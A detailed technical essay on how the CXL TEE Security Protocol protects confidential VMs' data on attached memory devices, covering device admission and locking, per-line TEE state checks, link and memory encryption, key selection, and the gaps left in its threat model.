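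Glisse noted that every CXL memory device so far had a processor core inside its controller chip. An attacker who took over that core, through rogue firmware or a firmware bug, could use one confidential VM to reach the memory of another. The fabric manager, which assigns memory to hosts, posed a similar risk. On a slide, Glisse also objected to having to trust every switch on the path, as IDE requires.

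Glisse's warning that an attacker could find known patterns in the encrypted traffic looks weaker than the rest. All VMs share the link's key, so the attacker could rent a VM, send the patterns and tap the cable to look for them. But according to the same slides, IDE's counter makes identical plaintext encrypt differently each time. The attacker would not find the patterns, but could still learn something from the timing and volume of traffic.

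*How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, ACM Queue, 2023) examined the protections that CXL 3.0 did have. A host could reach at most 16 memory regions on a multi-headed device. Each host or accelerator sharing a fabric-attached device could reach eight. An operator could hide blocks inside those regions, but only blocks of at least 64 MB. A hypervisor gives memory to VMs in 4 KB pages, 16,384 of which fit in 64 MB, so these controls are far too coarse to follow which VM owns which page.

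The regions also belonged to hosts and devices, not to VMs. Stark and colleagues found that the word "virtualization" did not appear in the specification. CXL's security implicitly depended on hosts and devices being trustworthy, which does not hold in a commercial cloud. Amazon, for example, rents out whole machines without a hypervisor, so the customer controls the host. Changing a region required the fabric manager, for which the specification defined no suitable interface.

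Stark and colleagues proposed capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant access to a particular range of memory. In one variant, the holder of a token can add restrictions but cannot remove them, because each restriction is hashed into the token's signature. Capabilities would let hosts that do not trust each other share small pieces of memory, which is a more general problem than keeping a hypervisor out of a VM's data. Including a token in every request would use a lot of bandwidth, since even a 128-bit signature would fill one of the four slots in a 68-byte flit. Stark and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet built such tokens into low-level hardware. TSP takes a simpler approach and marks memory as belonging to a TEE or not.

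### TDISP and CXL

TDISP assigns one interface of a PCIe device, usually a virtual function, to one confidential VM. A memory expander has no such interface, because every VM on the host reaches it through the same address map, and the requests do not identify which VM sent them.

In January 2023, *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) reported that the CXL Consortium was developing extensions for conditions specific to CXL. The extensions did not replace TDISP, which still governs virtualization over CXL.io, according to Synopsys. TSP also reuses TDISP's division of labour. A TEE Security Manager (TSM) enforces the security policy on the host and interacts with the device, while a Device Security Manager (DSM) enforces the policy inside the device.

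Under TDISP, a confidential VM establishes trust in a particular device and attaches its interface, whereas under TSP the memory becomes part of the platform. In a mailing-list reply about the Linux patch *PCI/TSM: Authenticate devices via platform TSM*, a kernel developer compared TSP memory to ordinary DDR memory, in that the operating system only has to check with the TSM whether an address can become private. Guests therefore need no new driver, but they never examine the memory device themselves and rely on the host's TSM to have done so.

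### The threat model of CXL 3.1

TSP arrived with CXL 3.1 in November 2023. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1* (Das Sharma and Wagh) describes it as a way to include directly attached memory devices in a confidential VM's trust boundary. A slide in *Introducing the CXL 3.X Specification* (Natu, 2025) dates the first version of TSP to CXL 3.0, but appears to be one version off. The slide also lists the protection of late poison messages under CXL 3.1, while the presentation's summary lists it under 3.2.

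The full threat model is in the *CXL Specification*, which the CXL Consortium releases under an evaluation agreement. The outline below relies on accounts by Das Sharma and Wagh, by Natu, and by Bertani and colleagues. Caraccio, a co-author of the last account, works for the memory maker Micron. The specification also distinguishes "selective trust" from "comprehensive trust", but none of the three accounts explains the difference.

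**Assets.** TSP protects the data that confidential VMs store on the device and the device settings on which that protection depends. Bertani and colleagues state the same integrity principle that AMD uses for SEV-SNP: if a confidential VM can read one of its private pages, it must read the value it last wrote there.

The main adversary is software outside any TEE, including the hypervisor, the host operating system and ordinary VMs. The TSM locks the device's configuration so that this software cannot change it later. The device records which memory belongs to TEEs and can check each request against that record. As Bertani and colleagues describe it, the record distinguishes TEE memory from all other memory, but not one TEE's memory from another's. Keeping two confidential VMs apart therefore depends on the processor that runs them and on any separate encryption keys they have. This separation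 matters because a hostile customer may well rent a confidential VM too.

Three mechanisms address attackers with physical access. Authentication is meant to expose a swapped device, memory encryption protects data in the DRAM chips, and IDE protects data crossing the cable. IDE is optional, so a system is fully protected against an attacker with an interposer only if the operator has turned IDE on.

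Stark and colleagues had complained that CXL 3.0 let accelerators access other devices' memory without any standard protection. CXL 3.1 went further by letting an accelerator send CXL.mem requests through a switch to a memory device without involving the host. TSP avoids this problem by applying only to certain hardware layouts.

The main restriction is that the memory device, called the target in TSP, must be directly connected to the host. Synopsys describes this as communication between the target and the host's root ports "without intermediaries in the middle of the two". Excluding switches addresses Glisse's objection to trusting them, but it also excludes memory pooled through switches. The two headline features of CXL 3.1, larger switched fabrics and confidential memory, therefore could not be used together.

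A directly connected device can still be shared. Bertani and colleagues list multi-headed devices within TSP's scope, including those that can move capacity between hosts. Several hosts, each with its own hypervisor and confidential VMs, can therefore connect to the same controller chip. A later section covers the layouts that TSP leaves out.

The trusted computing base is larger for CXL memory protected by TSP than for local memory. It still includes the processor and the confidential VM's code, but TSP adds the TSM, the hardware root of trust behind it, and the parts of the memory device that enforce the rules, including the DSM. The hypervisor, the host operating system and ordinary VMs stay outside. According to *Unlocking CXL's Potential Q&A* (2025), from the storage industry association SNIA, TSP defines only the interface between processor and device. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and similar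 designs still determine what happens inside the processor.

How much a customer must trust the device depends on where the data is encrypted. If the processor encrypts the data before sending it, the device handles only ciphertext, and a compromised controller could corrupt or replay the data but not read it. If the device encrypts the data, its controller has access to all the plaintext. Both designs add a chip to the TCB that has its own firmware and often comes from a different manufacturer than the processor.

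### Where the protection ends

Bertani and colleagues summarise what the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, expects such systems to resist. The list includes attacks by host software, attacks on attestation and data transport, and basic physical attacks such as monitoring a bus or extracting data from chilled DRAM. Availability, side channels and sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. Integrity, rollback and replay are not clearly in or out of scope, and vendors handle them differently. The table applies a similar list to TSP, using the features described above.

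| Threat | Position under TSP |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor or ordinary VM accesses a confidential VM's data on the device | Covered, if the host enables the device's access checks |
| Hypervisor changes the device's address settings | Covered by locking the configuration |
| Interposer on the cable | Covered when IDE is on |
| Counterfeit device | Covered by authentication |
| Someone reads the DRAM chips | Covered by memory encryption |
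| Someone restores old data in the DRAM chips | Conflicts with the stated principle, but access checks do not detect it |
| Denial of service | No protection |
| Timing and access patterns | Little protection beyond IDE's encryption of addresses |
| Genuine device that misbehaves | Trusted |

Protection against several of the covered threats depends on choices by the manufacturer or operator. A device advertises which access checks it supports, for reads, writes or both, and the host decides which to enable. The standard recommends AES-XTS with 256-bit keys for memory encryption but permits other algorithms, including vendors' own. Two devices that support TSP can therefore give quite different protection. CXL 4.0 may have changed some of this, since *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0* (Benavides and Wagh, 2025) lists security among the new version's improvements.

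TSP uses access control to enforce its integrity principle, that a read returns the last value written. Like SEV-SNP's page table, this mechanism checks who is making a request but not whether the data is current, so it would miss a replay inside the DRAM. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) reports that both AMD and Intel exclude memory integrity and sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, whereas Bertani and colleagues credit both with protection against data corruption. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to changes made from outside the processor and the second to attacks by software. TSP's integrity principle is best read as protection against software attacks.

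Bertani and colleagues compare four commercial designs, all of which leave denial of service against the guest out of scope, much as IDE does for the link. This seems reasonable for a threat model about secrecy and integrity, but moving more of a VM's memory to a shared device lets more parties crash the VM.

The exposure of access patterns is a more serious omission. IDE encrypts addresses on the CXL link, but the device then sends them to its DRAM chips over ordinary wires on the board, where a probe can record them. *ShieldCXL* (2025), a research proposal, uses a stricter threat model. It trusts only the processor and CXL chips, not the DRAM chips, and assumes that an attacker can watch and alter traffic on both the CXL channel and the wires to the DRAM. It obscures the traffic on the channel and surrounds the exposed wiring with an intrusion-detecting seal like those used in cryptographic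 modules. TSP requires neither measure.

Software may be able to observe access patterns too. Natu describes a monitoring unit, new in CXL 3.2, that counts accesses inside a memory device and reports the most heavily used areas to host software. Operators want this information so they can move busy pages to faster memory. But the hypervisor could use the same reports to see which parts of a confidential VM's memory are active, unless the device excludes those parts from the reports. The extra leak may be small, because hypervisors can already track a guest's page accesses through page faults. The monitoring unit would reduce the overhead of that tracking and avoid page faults that the guest could notice.

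The largest assumption is that an authenticated device behaves correctly. Its certificate and signed measurements do not rule out a flaw in the address logic, a backdoor unknown to the manufacturer, or a firmware bug that an attacker exploits after the measurement. Boje notes that a device could pass every check at start-up and later begin mapping two addresses to the same memory. Glisse's rogue device is thus still possible under TSP, although an attacker now has to compromise a genuine product or its supply chain rather than just plug in a fake.

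## 2023: how the TEE Security Protocol admits a memory device and guards each cache line

Before any confidential VM runs, the host uses TSP to authenticate the memory device, choose its security settings and lock them. While VMs run, the device keeps a mark, called the TE State, for each piece of its memory, recording whether that piece belongs to a confidential VM. Every request from the processor also carries a mark, called the TEE Intent, and the device can reject a request whose TEE Intent does not match the memory's TE State.

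The CXL Consortium introduced compliance tests for TSP on 16 November 2023, the month it released CXL 3.1, and added them to the standard with CXL 3.2. The tests specify how a device should behave for each message.

### From the capability bit to the lock

The tests attach the memory device directly to a single host. TSP calls the host the initiator and the device the target, and the message names come from these terms.

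1. The host reads a capability register on the device and checks a bit called TSP Capable.
2. The host opens an SPDM session through Data Object Exchange, a mailbox defined by PCIe. Over this session it authenticates the device and reads its firmware measurements.
3. The host sends Get Target TSP Version. A device built to CXL 3.1 answers 1.0.
4. The host sends Get Target Capabilities. The device lists the ways it can change TE State, the access checks it can make and the kinds of encryption it offers.
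5. With Set Target Configuration, the host switches on the features it wants.
6. The host sends Lock Target Configuration. The device then rejects changes to those settings and starts accepting requests marked as coming from a TEE.

A device has no register that gives the CXL specification version it follows. According to the CXL Consortium's *“An Overview of the CXL 3.X Specification” Webinar Q&A Recap*, this is deliberate, because software should look for individual features instead. A buyer who asks for "a CXL 3.1 device" has therefore not necessarily asked for TSP.

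CXL 1.1 and 2.0 devices cannot gain TSP through a firmware update alone, because they support only 68-byte flits. The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024), an amendment to CXL 3.1, excludes that format from TSP's scope. The amendment also requires SPDM 1.2 or newer.

### What the lock freezes

The lock is meant to stop the hypervisor from reprogramming the device's decoder so that one of the hypervisor's own addresses leads to a confidential VM's data. For devices that track coherence themselves, the 2024 amendment requires the host to program the decoders before locking the device. The same order makes sense for any device, since locking unfinished settings would be useless.

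In March 2025, the CXL Consortium issued errata that name some of the other settings the lock must cover, because changing them would alter how the running link behaves. They include the registers of the Flex Bus port, which is the device's end of the link, and the IDE control register. If the IDE control register were left unlocked, the hypervisor could interfere with link encryption after a confidential VM had started to depend on it. The errata also list these registers among the things to secure on the host, because locking the device protects only its end of the link.

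The host can also ask for a configuration report, which contains the device's main CXL registers, its link registers, an entry for every address decoder and, optionally, the IDE settings. Going by the field sizes in the errata, a report with the IDE settings takes 220 bytes plus 32 for each decoder, or 348 bytes for a device with four decoders. The host can use the report to check that the address ranges were correct when it locked them. The older lock bit that Boje describes does not allow this check.

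The report only shows what the registers contain, so it would not expose a device like Boje's that translates addresses wrongly on purpose.

Confidential VMs start and stop while the device is locked, so the host must still be able to change the TE State of memory and to install and clear encryption keys. The compliance tests do both on a locked device. Locking also changes how the device responds on the interface that management software uses, and the consortium warns that this may affect existing software.

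Arora (2025) names the device's three security states in *Enhancing Security in CXL*, a presentation for the chip-design software company Siemens EDA. A device starts in CONFIG_UNLOCKED and moves to CONFIG_LOCKED when the host locks it. After a security breach it enters ERROR, where it must not expose confidential data.

### Who locks the device, and when

Two sources disagree about when the memory device is admitted. In a reply about the Linux patch *PCI/IDE: Add IDE establishment helpers*, a kernel developer says that the TSP specification assigns this step to software that runs before the operating system, so the memory is already inside the trusted computing base when Linux starts. If the system uses IDE on the CXL link, the same software also sets that up. Arora's slides instead describe a process in which the hypervisor configures the device for a confidential VM and then requests that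 the TEE Security Manager (TSM) lock it.

The developer's account is more convincing because it reports what the specification says and suits a memory expander, which serves every VM on the host at once. Arora's version resembles TDISP's procedure, perhaps because so much of TSP comes from TDISP.

The difference has limited effect on security, because in both cases the protection depends on a check by a component that the operator cannot alter. A hypervisor gains nothing by requesting the lock if the TSM then reads the configuration report and rejects bad settings. Early software is no safer by itself, because an operator who controls the server can usually change its firmware.

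Boot-time admission sets the security features of a machine's CXL memory once for all its future tenants. An operator cannot turn on write checks for one customer and leave them off for the next without returning the device to its unlocked state.

### What a tenant can learn from attestation

A slide in *Increasing AI and HPC Application Performance with CXL Fabrics* (Bowman, Dattaprasad and Scargall, 2024) lists the ability to "cryptographically verify correct configuration" of the trusted environment as a benefit of TSP. The host does this verification. It receives the device's certificate, measurements, list of capabilities and configuration report over an SPDM session in which the guest has no part.

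A tenant has the processor's own attestation report, which can include the processor's firmware version. If the tenant knows that this firmware refuses unsuitable memory devices, the report is indirect evidence that the CXL memory is acceptable.

TSP alone does not give a tenant direct evidence about the memory. Suppose a hospital may process patient records only on memory with encrypted contents and an encrypted link. Through TSP, it cannot find out who made the expander, what firmware the expander runs, whether IDE is on, which access checks the host enabled, or which of its own pages are on the expander. A processor maker could add the device's measurements to the processor's report, because TSP leaves the processor's internals to its designer. Otherwise, the hospital has to trust either the processor maker's admission policy or the operator, and confidential computing is meant to remove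 the need to trust the operator.

TDISP gives the guest a bigger role than TSP does. The Linux patch *PCI/TSM: Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support* creates a file called "accept" inside the confidential VM. The device stays in its locked state until the guest writes "1" to that file, which moves the device to a RUN state with access to the guest's private memory. Arora's list of TSP states has no RUN state, so the guest has no similar step at which it could refuse the device.

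The guest's weaker position follows from the purpose of TSP. An operating system needs memory from its first instruction, so it cannot run a driver to inspect that memory before using it. The same is true of local DRAM, which tenants are not expected to attest. But a CXL expander poses more risk than a local memory module because it has its own processor core and firmware and may handle plaintext. A local module is passive and holds only ciphertext if the processor encrypts its memory.

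### Marks on requests and replies

Glisse complained in 2022 that a CXL message had no room to identify its sender. TSP gets around this by adding operation codes instead of a new field, so messages don't get longer. An ordinary read is MemRd and a read from a confidential VM is MemRdTEE, and writes have the same two forms. The device returns data as MemData or MemDataTEE and acknowledges a write with Cmp or CmpTEE. The operation code in a request gives the TEE Intent, while the one in a reply gives the TEE State that the device has on record.

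The processor has to choose the code in hardware, based on whether a confidential VM is using its private memory. If the hypervisor could choose the code, every later check would be useless.

An interposer on an unencrypted cable could also forge the mark. For speculative reads, which start a memory access early to save time, the ordinary code is 1000 and the TEE code is 1100, which differ by one bit. IDE prevents this by encrypting and authenticating the code along with the rest of the request.

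TSP nevertheless makes IDE optional. The kernel developer who discussed boot-time admission argues that a system does not need link encryption if the processor encrypts the data first. That is right about secrecy, since an eavesdropper would see only ciphertext, but doubtful for integrity, because an interposer could turn an ordinary write into a TEE write and the device would let it overwrite a confidential VM's line.

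The TE State is a single bit, set to 1 for TEE memory and 0 for all other memory, so the device's check cannot isolate two confidential VMs on the same host from each other.

### Three ways to change the state

When a confidential VM starts, the hypervisor gives it pages that ordinary software used before and takes them back when the VM stops. TSP offers three ways to update the TE State for these transfers.

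With implicit state changes, a TEE write to a 64-byte line sets the line's state to 1 as it stores the data, and an ordinary write sets it to 0. The host sends no additional messages to change the state.

In-band explicit changes use a request called TEUpdate, which travels over CXL.mem like a read or a write. It contains an address, the new state and a length index, which selects from a list of block sizes that the host and device settled during configuration. In the earlier example of memory interleaved in 256-byte pieces across sixteen devices, a 4 KB page has one piece on every device, so no single device can update the whole page. The CXL Consortium therefore lets the host set the low address bits of a TEUpdate to direct the message to a particular device. The device then ignores those bits and applies the change to the whole aligned block, or at least to the part it stores. Converting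 the page would apparently take sixteen messages.

Out-of-band explicit changes use the Set Target TE State message, which the host sends through the SPDM session. The session's encryption proves that the message comes from whoever admitted the device. TEUpdate has no such proof, so the processor must ensure that only trusted components can trigger it. But an out-of-band message has to pass through a mailbox, and both sides have to process it cryptographically. It is probably too slow for a VM that gains and loses pages every second, and better suited to setting aside a large region once.

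An explicit change alters a cache line's state but not necessarily its data. In one of Arora's test sequences, an ordinary VM reads pattern A, the host changes the line's state from 0 to 1, and a confidential VM then reads the same pattern A. Keeping the data is harmless when the state changes from 0 to 1, as long as the confidential VM does not trust what it finds in new memory.

Clearing the TE State could expose data left over from a confidential VM. If the host clears the state after the VM has stopped, the next ordinary read passes the check and returns whatever the DRAM contains. The compliance tests don't cover this case, because after clearing the state they have the ordinary VM write to the line before reading it. A device may offer a feature that overwrites the affected memory with zeros before it reports an explicit TE State change as complete. If the device lacks this feature,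 trusted software on the host has to erase the memory first, or encryption has to make the leftover data unreadable.

### The cost of one bit per line

Tracking every 64-byte line separately takes a lot of storage. One TiB of memory contains 2³⁴ lines, so one bit per line takes 2 GiB, or about 0.2% of the capacity.

| Size of each tracked block | Blocks per TiB | Storage for TE State |
|---|---|---|
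| 64 bytes | 17.2 billion | 2 GiB |
| 4 KiB | 268 million | 32 MiB |
| 2 MiB | 524,288 | 64 KiB |

A controller chip could hold the 64 KiB in its own memory, and perhaps the 32 MiB at some expense. It could not hold 2 GiB, so a device that tracks single lines has to keep most of the marks in DRAM. If the marks are in a separate area, some requests will need a second DRAM access. The device can avoid that by storing each mark next to its line. CXL 3.1 allows up to 32 additional metadata bits per line, and Das Sharma and Wagh mention access control as one use for them. The CXL Consortium (2024) lists a feature for storing such bits among the security improvements in CXL 3.2. The standard leaves the device's internal design to the manufacturer, so products may differ in how they store the marks.

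Storing the mark next to the data works well for reads, since both arrive together. Writes are more awkward because the device must check the old state before storing new data, so a plain write may now require a read first. Larger blocks reduce these extra reads because a small cache of marks then covers much more memory.

### Read and write checks, step by step

Read access control makes the device return all ones instead of the data when a read's TEE Intent does not match the stored TE State. Write access control makes the device drop a write with the same mismatch. The table follows the CXL Consortium's test for a device with explicit in-band TE State changes and both access controls switched on. All requests go to the same 64-byte line.

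| Step | Request | TE State | Reply marked as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host sends TEUpdate to set the state | 1 | – | Line becomes TEE memory |
| 2 | Confidential VM writes pattern A | 1 | TEE | Device stores A |
| 3 | Confidential VM reads | 1 | TEE | A |
| 4 | Ordinary VM writes pattern B | 1 | TEE | Device drops the write |
| 5 | Ordinary VM reads | 1 | TEE | All ones |
| 6 | Confidential VM reads | 1 | TEE | A |
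| 7 | Host sends TEUpdate to clear the state | 0 | – | Line becomes ordinary memory |
| 8 | Ordinary VM writes A | 0 | Non-TEE | Device stores A |
| 9 | Ordinary VM reads | 0 | Non-TEE | A |
| 10 | Confidential VM writes B | 0 | Non-TEE | Device drops the write |
| 11 | Confidential VM reads | 0 | Non-TEE | All ones |
| 12 | Ordinary VM reads | 0 | Non-TEE | A |

In steps 4 to 6, the device stops a hostile hypervisor from changing or reading the line. In steps 10 and 11, it refuses the confidential VM's requests in the same way, which protects the VM too. If the hypervisor has tricked the VM into treating ordinary memory as private, the VM's secrets don't reach a line that everyone can read.

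The device still answers every refused request. The write in step 4 gets a normal acknowledgement, and only the mark on the reply shows that it was refused. For reads, too, only the mark distinguishes a refusal from real data, because a program may well have stored all ones. The processor therefore has to compare the mark on each reply with the request it sent. Its manufacturer decides what it does after a mismatch, such as stopping the VM.

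The write check also helps with stale data in the processor's caches. Suppose the hypervisor writes to a page and then hands it to a confidential VM. The written line may still be in a cache, and the processor may not send it to the device until after the handover. With write access control, the late write arrives without a TEE mark and the device drops it. Without the check, the processor has to flush such lines before every change of state, and any line it misses could overwrite the confidential VM's data.

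Devices have to apply these rules correctly while many requests are in progress. Siemens' *CXL Security Stack Verification and its Challenges* (2025) lists in-band state changes combined with read and write checks among the scenarios that are hard to verify. The consortium's test sends its requests one at a time, so a device could pass it and still mishandle a write that arrives during a state change.

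### Implicit changes and the loss of data

The outcome differs on a device that uses implicit changes. The consortium has a separate test for this mode with read access control switched on. In both columns below, the confidential VM has already written A to the line.

| Next request | Explicit changes, both checks on | Implicit changes, read check on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM reads | All ones | All ones |
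| Ordinary VM writes B | Device drops the write | B replaces A, and the state becomes 0 |
| Ordinary VM reads again | All ones | B |
| Confidential VM reads | A | All ones, in a reply marked non-TEE |

The secret stays confidential in both modes because the ordinary VM never receives A, but in implicit mode a single ordinary write permanently destroys the data. The device cannot reject that write because it treats any ordinary write as a legitimate change of ownership. The CXL Consortium therefore allows a device to offer write access control only if it also supports explicit changes.

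Under the integrity principle that AMD uses for SEV-SNP, a confidential VM that can read its private memory must get the value it last wrote. Implicit mode doesn't preserve a value that untrusted software overwrites, but it satisfies the principle by keeping the VM from reading the replacement. The VM gets neither value, and the mark on the reply reveals the interference. A hypervisor that replays an old ciphertext also fails, because its write clears the TE State. Implicit mode thus turns an attack on integrity into denial of service, which TSP does not try to prevent.

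All of this assumes that the processor acts on the mark. If it passed the all-ones value to the program instead, the result could be worse than a crash, because a 64-bit field in which each bit grants one permission would then grant every permission. Although the hypervisor could not change the value, it could choose which cache line was affected.

Protection is less certain for partial writes, because both tests write whole lines. Suppose the hypervisor overwrote a line and a confidential VM then changed only 8 bytes of it. If the device merged the two writes and set the state to 1, the hypervisor's other 56 bytes would look genuine. A careful design would either have the processor read the line first and detect the mismatch, or refuse partial writes in this mode.

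The consortium also tests implicit changes without read access control. The device then returns the stored TE State with the data, and the host decides whether to accept the data. This works if the processor reliably discards data whose TE State doesn't match the request, or if the data is still encrypted when it reaches the processor. A device that encrypts the memory itself decrypts each line before sending it. If a hypervisor requested a confidential VM's line, the device would therefore send plaintext to the processor, and only the processor's check would keep it from the hypervisor.

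Explicit changes with both checks are better for data that a tenant cannot easily recreate. Implicit mode needs fewer messages and suits memory that is often reassigned, but it lets any buggy driver on the host destroy some of a confidential VM's data.

### Required and optional features

The compliance document says that a device's TSP features "are almost all optional" under CXL, but it sets a somewhat higher minimum for confidential computing. The table combines that minimum with the capability list in the 2024 amendment and the kernel developer's account of IDE.

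| Feature | Needed for confidential computing? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit state changes | At least one of the three kinds of change | Device must also support TEUpdate for 64-byte blocks |
| In-band explicit changes (TEUpdate) | At least one of the three | Device lists the block sizes it supports |
| Out-of-band explicit changes | At least one of the three | Device lists the block sizes it supports |
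| Write access control | No | Device must support an explicit method |
| Read access control | No | Device must support at least one kind of change |
| Overwriting with zeros after a change | Not on the list | Device must support an explicit method |
| Encryption by the device | Only if the processor does not encrypt | – |
| IDE on the link | No | – |

The TSP Capable bit means only that a device understands TSP messages. A device can set the bit and still fall short of this minimum, because the capability list allows it to report support for none of the state changes or checks.

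One reasonable argument for so much choice is that processors already differ in what they check. A processor that works like SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor's writes to private pages before they leave the chip, so it would gain little from a second write check in the device. It doesn't stop the hypervisor's reads, so it would need the device's read check unless it also encrypted the data. A processor that encrypts everything and checks every access could use a much simpler and cheaper memory device. If TSP required every feature, buyers would pay for protection they already had.

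Some combinations of processor and device are unsafe because each side leaves a necessary check to the other. For example, a device may support explicit TE State changes but not write access control. An ordinary write does not change the TE State in this mode, and the device has no check that would reject it. The device would presumably store the hypervisor's data in a line still marked as TEE memory, and the confidential VM would read that data back with a matching mark. If the processor encrypts, the hypervisor could write back an old ciphertext and restore an old value undetected. This replay attack needs no access to the hardware, and only a write check in the processor would stop it. A processor without that check, paired with this device, still nominally meets the minimum for confidential computing.

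The component that admits the device therefore needs its own policy. It should determine which accesses its processor leaves unchecked and reject any device that cannot check those accesses. TSP provides the information for this decision but does not specify what to require, and a tenant can see the requirements only if the processor maker publishes the policy.

Passing compliance tests does not show that a device supports every TSP feature either. A device takes only the tests for features it reports, so one without write access control never goes through step 4 of the trace above. The test of the capability list checks for the required features and any others the tester expects. Official testing also lagged behind the specification. According to Natu, the consortium began testing for CXL 2.0 only in December 2024. A buyer who needs TSP should ask for the device's response to Get Target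 Capabilities, which lists the features it supports.

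## 2023: encrypting stored data at the processor or at the memory device

TSP's access checks do not protect DRAM modules removed from the device. A CXL Consortium white paper (2023) therefore lists memory encryption as a separate part of the TSP architecture, alongside access control and link encryption.

For confidential computing, the CXL Consortium's compliance tests require stored data to be encrypted by either the processor or the memory device. With initiator-based encryption, the processor encrypts each cache line before sending it, and the device stores the ciphertext. With target-based encryption, the device receives the line in readable form and encrypts it before writing it to its DRAM.

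### Encryption in the processor

Initiator-based encryption requires almost nothing of the device. In the CXL Consortium's test, the host sets all the device's encryption flags to zero and locks the device. The host then encrypts a known pattern, writes it, reads it back, decrypts it and checks that it is unchanged. The printed pass criterion requires the decrypted data *not* to match, which contradicts the test's last step and is presumably a misprint.

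Intel's processors already encrypt local memory in this way. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes a design much like AMD's. A number called a KeyID selects the key for each page, and the upper bits of the physical address carry it through the chip. Confidential VMs have their own range of KeyIDs, and the hardware stops the hypervisor from forming an address that contains a KeyID in that range.

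This protection does not automatically extend to CXL memory. Intel (2026) warns in its *Architecture Memory Encryption Technologies Specification* that the encryption features a processor reports may not cover memory controllers attached over CXL. The firmware has to use the EFI_MEMORY_CPU_CRYPTO flag to show the operating system which regions the processor can encrypt. An operator can check this flag to find out whether the encryption covers a server's expander, but a tenant inside a VM cannot see the host's memory map, where the flag appears.

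In a server with several processors, each processor has its own key for a given KeyID. Separate keys suit pooling, because a host that takes over another host's memory finds only ciphertext that it can't decrypt. They don't suit sharing, because several hosts can use the same encrypted data only if they all have the same key, as Warner (2023) points out in *Thoughts on Security for CXL 3.x GFAM Clusters with Embedded Compute*. Someone then has to distribute that key, and it no longer stays inside one chip.

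### Choosing the device's key by identifier

A device that encrypts for several tenants must select the right key for each request. Intel's patent *Memory encryption engine interface in compute express link (CXL) attached memory controllers* describes a way to do this, with a priority date of August 2020, three years before TSP. Like TSP, it has one security manager on the host (TSM) and another in the device (DSM). The patent explains reasoning that the compliance tests leave out, though it is not evidence of what any product does.

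In one version of the design, the key identifier occupies the top bits of the memory address. Supporting 512 keys takes 9 bits, which leaves 43 bits of a 52-bit address, enough for 8 TiB of memory. The alternative is to send the identifier in a separate field, which leaves the address intact but makes each request longer. In TSP, the identifier that accompanies a request is called a CKID.

Intel describes how a new confidential VM gets its key:

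1. The hypervisor chooses some device memory and a key identifier, and passes both to the TSM.
2. The TSM asks the DSM for a random key under that identifier.
3. The DSM loads the key into the device's encryption engine and confirms.
4. The TSM initialises the memory using the new key.
5. The VM starts using the memory. The processor attaches the identifier to the VM's requests and does not let the hypervisor or another VM use it.

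The hypervisor chooses a number but never has access to the key. The TSM presumably has to check that no other VM is already using the number, since a hostile hypervisor could otherwise give two tenants the same key.

TSP has two messages for setting such a key. With Set Target CKID Specific Key, the host supplies the key. With Set Target CKID Random Key, the device generates the key, and the host can contribute some randomness. A random key is safer for ordinary DRAM because no copy exists outside the device. According to Intel, persistent memory needs a key from the host so that its contents remain readable after a power cycle.

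### Key types and invalid identifiers

Each CKID is either an OSCKID, for ordinary software, or a TVMCKID, for confidential VMs. The CXL Consortium tests both types with one identifier and one cache line, first loading a key as an OSCKID and later loading a key as a TVMCKID.

| Key type | Request comes from | Write | Read returns | Reply marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCKID | Ordinary VM | Device stores it | The data | Non-TEE |
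| OSCKID | Confidential VM | Device drops it | All ones | Non-TEE |
| TVMCKID | Confidential VM | Device stores it | The data | TEE |
| TVMCKID | Ordinary VM | Device drops it | All ones | TEE |

The results look like those of TSP's read and write access controls, but the test does not enable those controls. The device rejects the requests based only on the key's type.

The type check protects the use of a key but not the cache line being accessed. If a hypervisor requests a confidential VM's line but attaches an OSCKID, the key type matches the request and the check passes. The device would then return noise on a read, because it decrypts the line with the wrong key, and overwrite the VM's data on a write. Only the TE State together with write access control prevents this overwrite.

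As long as neither key changes, the same stored line produces the same noise each time, so the hypervisor could use the noise to see when the VM's data changes and when it returns to an earlier value. Intel anticipated this and allowed for a device to guarantee that it never reveals a confidential VM's data in any form, including ciphertext that it has decrypted with a different key. In TSP, read access control provides this guarantee, but it is optional.

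Some devices support only a limited range of CKIDs, and the host must set the first CKID and the number of CKIDs before it locks the device. Suppose a device supports eight CKIDs, starting at 16. To test whether the device enforces the range, the host enables only seven, so 16 to 22 are valid and 23 is not. The host writes pattern A under a valid CKID, then tries to write pattern B to the same line under 23. The device must drop that write and return all ones for a read under 23. Without this rule, a poorly designed device might check only the last few bits of a CKID and use one tenant's key for another tenant's request.

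### Binding a key to an address range

The device can also choose the key by address. The Set Target Range Specific Key and Set Target Range Random Key messages each contain a range number and a start and end address, and the first also contains the key. The device uses the range's key for every request to those addresses, so the requests need no CKID. In one of the CXL Consortium's tests, range 0 covers 4 KB.

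Intel intended range keys for memory that a machine sets aside in advance, such as the region for its older SGX enclaves or for a small controller inside the processor. Such regions rarely move, so the device can lock both the range and its key. If a request within a range also has a key identifier, the range's key takes priority in Intel's design.

A range key does not by itself protect data from the hypervisor. The device selects the key from the address alone, so it decrypts the line correctly for any requester. The key protects data from someone who removes the DRAM, but access control must block unauthorized requests. A CKID gives some protection even without access control, because a requester with a different identifier receives unintelligible data.

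Range keys are also impractical for giving each VM its own key. A hypervisor allocates memory in 4 KB pages that may be scattered, so in the worst case a VM with 64 GiB would need nearly 17 million ranges. A more realistic use is one key for each host's share of a multi-headed device, or for a large region that an operator reserves for one customer.

### Erasing data by clearing its key

Destroying the only copy of a key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable. The CXL Consortium tests this with a random key:

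1. The host asks for a random key and contributes a value X to its generation.
2. An ordinary VM writes pattern A and reads it back.
3. The host sends Clear Target CKID Key. A further read must not return A.
4. The host asks for another random key for the same CKID and contributes the same X. A read must still not return A.

The last step shows that X alone does not determine the key. If it did, the host could recreate the old key and recover the data. The device must add its own randomness.

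Erasing data by clearing its key takes one message, whereas overwriting 1 TB over a 64 GB/s link would take about 16 seconds. Clearing the key also answers Warner's question about decommissioned modules, provided that no copy of the key remains. If the host supplied the key, it may still have a copy, and the processor's caches may hold plaintext until trusted software flushes them.

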